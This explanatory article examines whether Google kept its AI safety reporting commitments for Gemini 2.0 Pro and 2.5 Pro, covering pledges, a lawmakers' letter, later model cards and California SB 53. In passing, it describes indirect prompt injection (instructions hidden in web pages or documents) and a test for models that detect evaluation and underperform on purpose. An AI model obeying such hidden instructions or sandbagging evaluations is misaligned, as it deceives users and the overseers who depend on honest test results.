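Google published test scores for 2.0 Pro on launch day but very little about its safety. The launch post covered safety in two short paragraphs. Google had trained the Gemini 2.0 models with a form of reinforcement learning in which Gemini criticized its own answers, and this made them better at handling sensitive requests. Google also used automated red teaming, in which software attacks a model to find its weaknesses. One weakness it looked for was indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document the model is likely to read.

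Both paragraphs describe methods but give no results. They also cover the 2.0 models as a group, so readers couldn't learn how often 2.0 Pro itself obeyed a hidden instruction, or whether Google had tested the model's ability to help someone make a weapon.

Companies normally publish safety results in a model card. Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, includes 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite but not 2.0 Pro. The only explanation is in a footnote: "Gemini 2.0 Pro was released as an experimental model only."

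The model's experimental status explains the missing model card only if experimental models don't need one. By then, Google had signed up to three sets of voluntary commitments on AI safety, and none of them contains an explicit exception for experimental releases.

### What Google had promised

On 21 July 2023, Google and six other companies promised the White House that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Each report should cover the company's safety tests, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. The promise applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text named GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the models at that frontier.

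In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which Google also agreed to follow. The code calls for transparency reports on "all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". The suggested contents of these reports are much the same as in the White House text.

Google and 15 other companies made the third set of commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The full text, published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to publicly report its capabilities and limitations. They must also explain "how,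 if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment, so a company that involved no outsiders still has to say so.

None of the three texts sets a deadline for publication, so a company could publish a report weeks after a release and still argue that it had kept its word. That argument doesn't cover 2.0 Pro, because Google never published a report on it.

### Whether 2.0 Pro was a frontier model

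The reach of the White House pledge depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, 2.0 Pro was well past the frontier, since Epoch AI's index puts it five points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out almost a year after Claude 2. But on that reading, many of today's small, cheap models would also count as frontier models, and the White House seems unlikely to have wanted that. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* describes the explicit focus on frontier models as one of the pledge's notable features.

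2.0 Pro was probably outside the White House pledge. If the pledge's frontier moves as new models are released, 2.0 Pro had to be more powerful overall than every model available on 5 February 2025 to be covered. It shared first place on LMArena, but LMArena ranks models by user preference, which is weak evidence of overall power. Epoch AI ranked it fourth at release, and o1 and DeepSeek-R1 beat it on most of the harder fixed tests.

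OpenAI used similar reasoning in April 2025, when it said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would get no safety report. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that OpenAI's own reasoning models did better than GPT-4.1 on many tests. Google could have made the same case for 2.0 Pro, but in its footnote it relied on the experimental label instead.

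The Seoul definition is wider, because it includes models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental is a borderline case, because it tied for first place with voters but ranked behind o1 on Epoch's index.

The G7 code is the most awkward of the three for Google. It covers significant releases whether or not they outperform other models, and a new flagship that Google announced on its main blog and offered to paying subscribers looks like one. However, the code is voluntary guidance by its own description. Reports under it should also include red-teaming results on a system's fitness for "moving beyond the development stage", and Google could say that an experimental model was still in that stage.

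### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The public argument began with the next model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also involved 2.0 Flash to a lesser extent. People who cite it as a scandal about 2.0 Pro have the wrong model. 2.0 Flash had been a finished product since 5 February, so Google couldn't excuse a delay by calling it experimental. The model card that Google DeepMind lists for 2.0 Flash is dated 15 April, 69 days later, although that is the date of the latest update and an earlier version may have existed.

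It was much easier to tell whether the White House pledge covered 2.5 Pro. Google announced on 25 March that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety report with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that the pledge almost certainly applied to the model.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that 2.5 Pro had no report because it was an experimental release, and that Google had already run safety tests. She said the company wanted to release such models in a limited way, collect feedback and improve them, and that it would publish the model card when the model went into production.

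This would also explain why 2.0 Pro has no card. If Google publishes the card with the production launch, a model that never reaches production won't have one, regardless of what tests Google ran or how many people used it.

Google had still not published a model card when Fortune's article appeared on 9 April. It had also not said whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, or its American counterpart had examined 2.5 Pro. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, told Fortune that companies unable to keep such basic promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly".

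Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Fortune put it at six pages and TIME at eight. Bankston called it "meager documentation" and saw a "race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Kahn and Nolan reported that he offered two possible explanations for the lack of detail. Either Google hadn't finished testing, or it had finished but was now holding back the results until a full release. Doshi's account fits the second explanation.

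Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this could leave out specialized versions of a model, such as one a company has trained further for cybersecurity, which may behave very differently from the original.

On 28 April, 34 days after releasing 2.5 Pro, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. According to TIME, the document concluded that the model showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them.

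(Fortune later put the longer report in late June. That may be a different document, since Google had promised a technical report with the finished version, which came out on 17 June.)

### The lawmakers' letter

Sixty UK parliamentarians had signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, when the activist group released it on 29 August. The number later rose to 63. The letter accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, especially the commitment to explain the role of outsiders. It also responded to Doshi's explanation, saying that the label "experimental" on a publicly accessible model "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations".

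The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. They also wanted a timetable for safety reports on all future models and, for each release, the names of the outside testers and the dates of their tests.

Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. In a statement quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the company said that its models went through "rigorous safety checks" and that the testers included the UK institute. It named three other testers to TIME, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it also said that the UK institute had received 2.5 Pro only after the public release.

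This admission seems more serious than the late card, because an institute that first sees a model after its release can't influence the decision to release it, while a report that arrives three weeks late can still inform users. The Seoul text asks companies to consider outside test results only "as appropriate", so this isn't a clear breach. Google's launch post for 2.0 Pro doesn't mention outside testers.

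Other companies had similar gaps, though that doesn't show whether Google kept its own promises. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's for 2.5 Pro. OpenAI published a safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after releasing the tool in February 2025, the same delay as for Google's card. TIME also wrote that xAI had yet to release any safety report for Grok 4, which came out in July. That was probably out of date, because xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) was last updated on 20 August, nine days before the letter. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group had picked Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

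### Should a trial release have a card?

Google argues that a trial exists to find problems. Users discover failures that the company's own testers missed, and the company fixes them, so a model card published on the first day would soon be out of date. A strict deadline could also make testers rush or lead a company to delay useful trials.

Google said it had already run the tests, so it could have published the results on the first day and revised them later. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that the company may update its cards as it improves a model. User feedback is a good reason to revise a card, but it is a weak reason for not publishing a first version.

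Critics argue that the risk depends on what a model can do and who can use it, and that a label changes neither. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory, compared the practice to a carmaker selling a vehicle and asking the public for feedback when the brakes fail. The comparison is a bit unfair to Google, which said it had tested the model for safety. But outsiders had no way to check that claim, which the reports were meant to let them do.

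The limits on a trial should matter too. Google has a better defense for 2.0 Pro than for 2.5 Pro, because 2.0 Pro had a paywall in the app and a daily cap in the API. Google soon opened 2.5 Pro to every free user of the app, posting that it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap". A cap of 50 requests a day makes it hard to run a large fraud or spam campaign, but it does much less to stop one patient person from asking for dangerous instructions.

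The safety results for 2.0 Flash can't simply stand in for those of 2.0 Pro, though Google might also say that Flash's card covered most of what mattered, since Epoch AI gives the two models the same overall score. 2.0 Pro was much better at recalling facts, so it might also recall more about toxins or explosives.

On balance, the critics have the better case that Google should have published at least a few pages of safety documentation on the first day. The omission probably did little harm for 2.0 Pro, because stronger models were already available elsewhere and Google replaced it within seven weeks. But that judgment is based on the model's test scores in other areas, and a model card would have let people check it.

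### Cards for later models

Google now publishes model cards much earlier. The table shows when it opened its top models to outside users and the dates of their cards. Except for 2.5 Pro's, the card dates come from Google DeepMind's list, which gives the latest update, so earlier versions may exist.

| Model | First outside access | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 5 February 2025 | None |
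| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, selected partners | 13 October 2026 |

Google no longer waits for the finished version of a model to publish safety documentation, since Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro both started as previews. For Gemini 3 Pro, it also published a separate report on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research by AI models, and harmful manipulation of people. Google introduced the underlying framework in May 2024 and updated it in February 2025, the month it launched 2.0 Pro. It therefore had a procedure for judging such risks at the time, but it published no result for 2.0 Pro.

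Google first gave a small group of cybersecurity partners access to Gemini 4 Argon, as *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported. The model card is dated 13 days later, the same day as the post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent outside testing and whether the model detects that it is being tested and underperforms on purpose. Even by the lawmakers' definition, access for a few partners is not yet deployment, so the 13-day gap is not a return to the practice of early 2025.

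The record for Gemini 4 Carbon is less clear. Google announced it on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Google DeepMind's list had no card for it as of 5 November, the date of the list's newest entry, but a card may have come with the wider release.

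### What California now requires

Google's reporting no longer depends only on promises, because California enacted SB 53, a law on the largest AI models, on 29 September 2025. Its preamble states that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Google's critics had been making a similar complaint since the spring.

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model, a deadline that all three voluntary texts left out. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including Google, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model card can serve as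 the report if it contains the required information. The maximum fine, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), is $1 million, which is little for a company of Google's size.

The law covers only models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later rounds of training. Google hasn't disclosed the figure for 2.0 Pro, so it is unclear whether the law would cover a similar model.

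The definition of "deploy" matters more for experimental releases. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless it does so "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. This exemption clearly covers giving a model to a safety institute or a hired testing firm. A company might try to stretch it to cover a public trial, since Google said it made experimental releases to gather feedback, and feedback is a kind of evaluation.

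It would be hard to argue that evaluation was the primary purpose of a release like 2.0 Pro. Google included the model in a paid subscription and gave reasons besides feedback for its experimental releases. Most subscribers presumably wanted help with their own work. Free access for developers in AI Studio, with low limits and a warning against production use, is closer to an evaluation. SB 53 doesn't say how to identify the primary purpose of a release that has several, so a company could still make this argument for another undocumented public trial.
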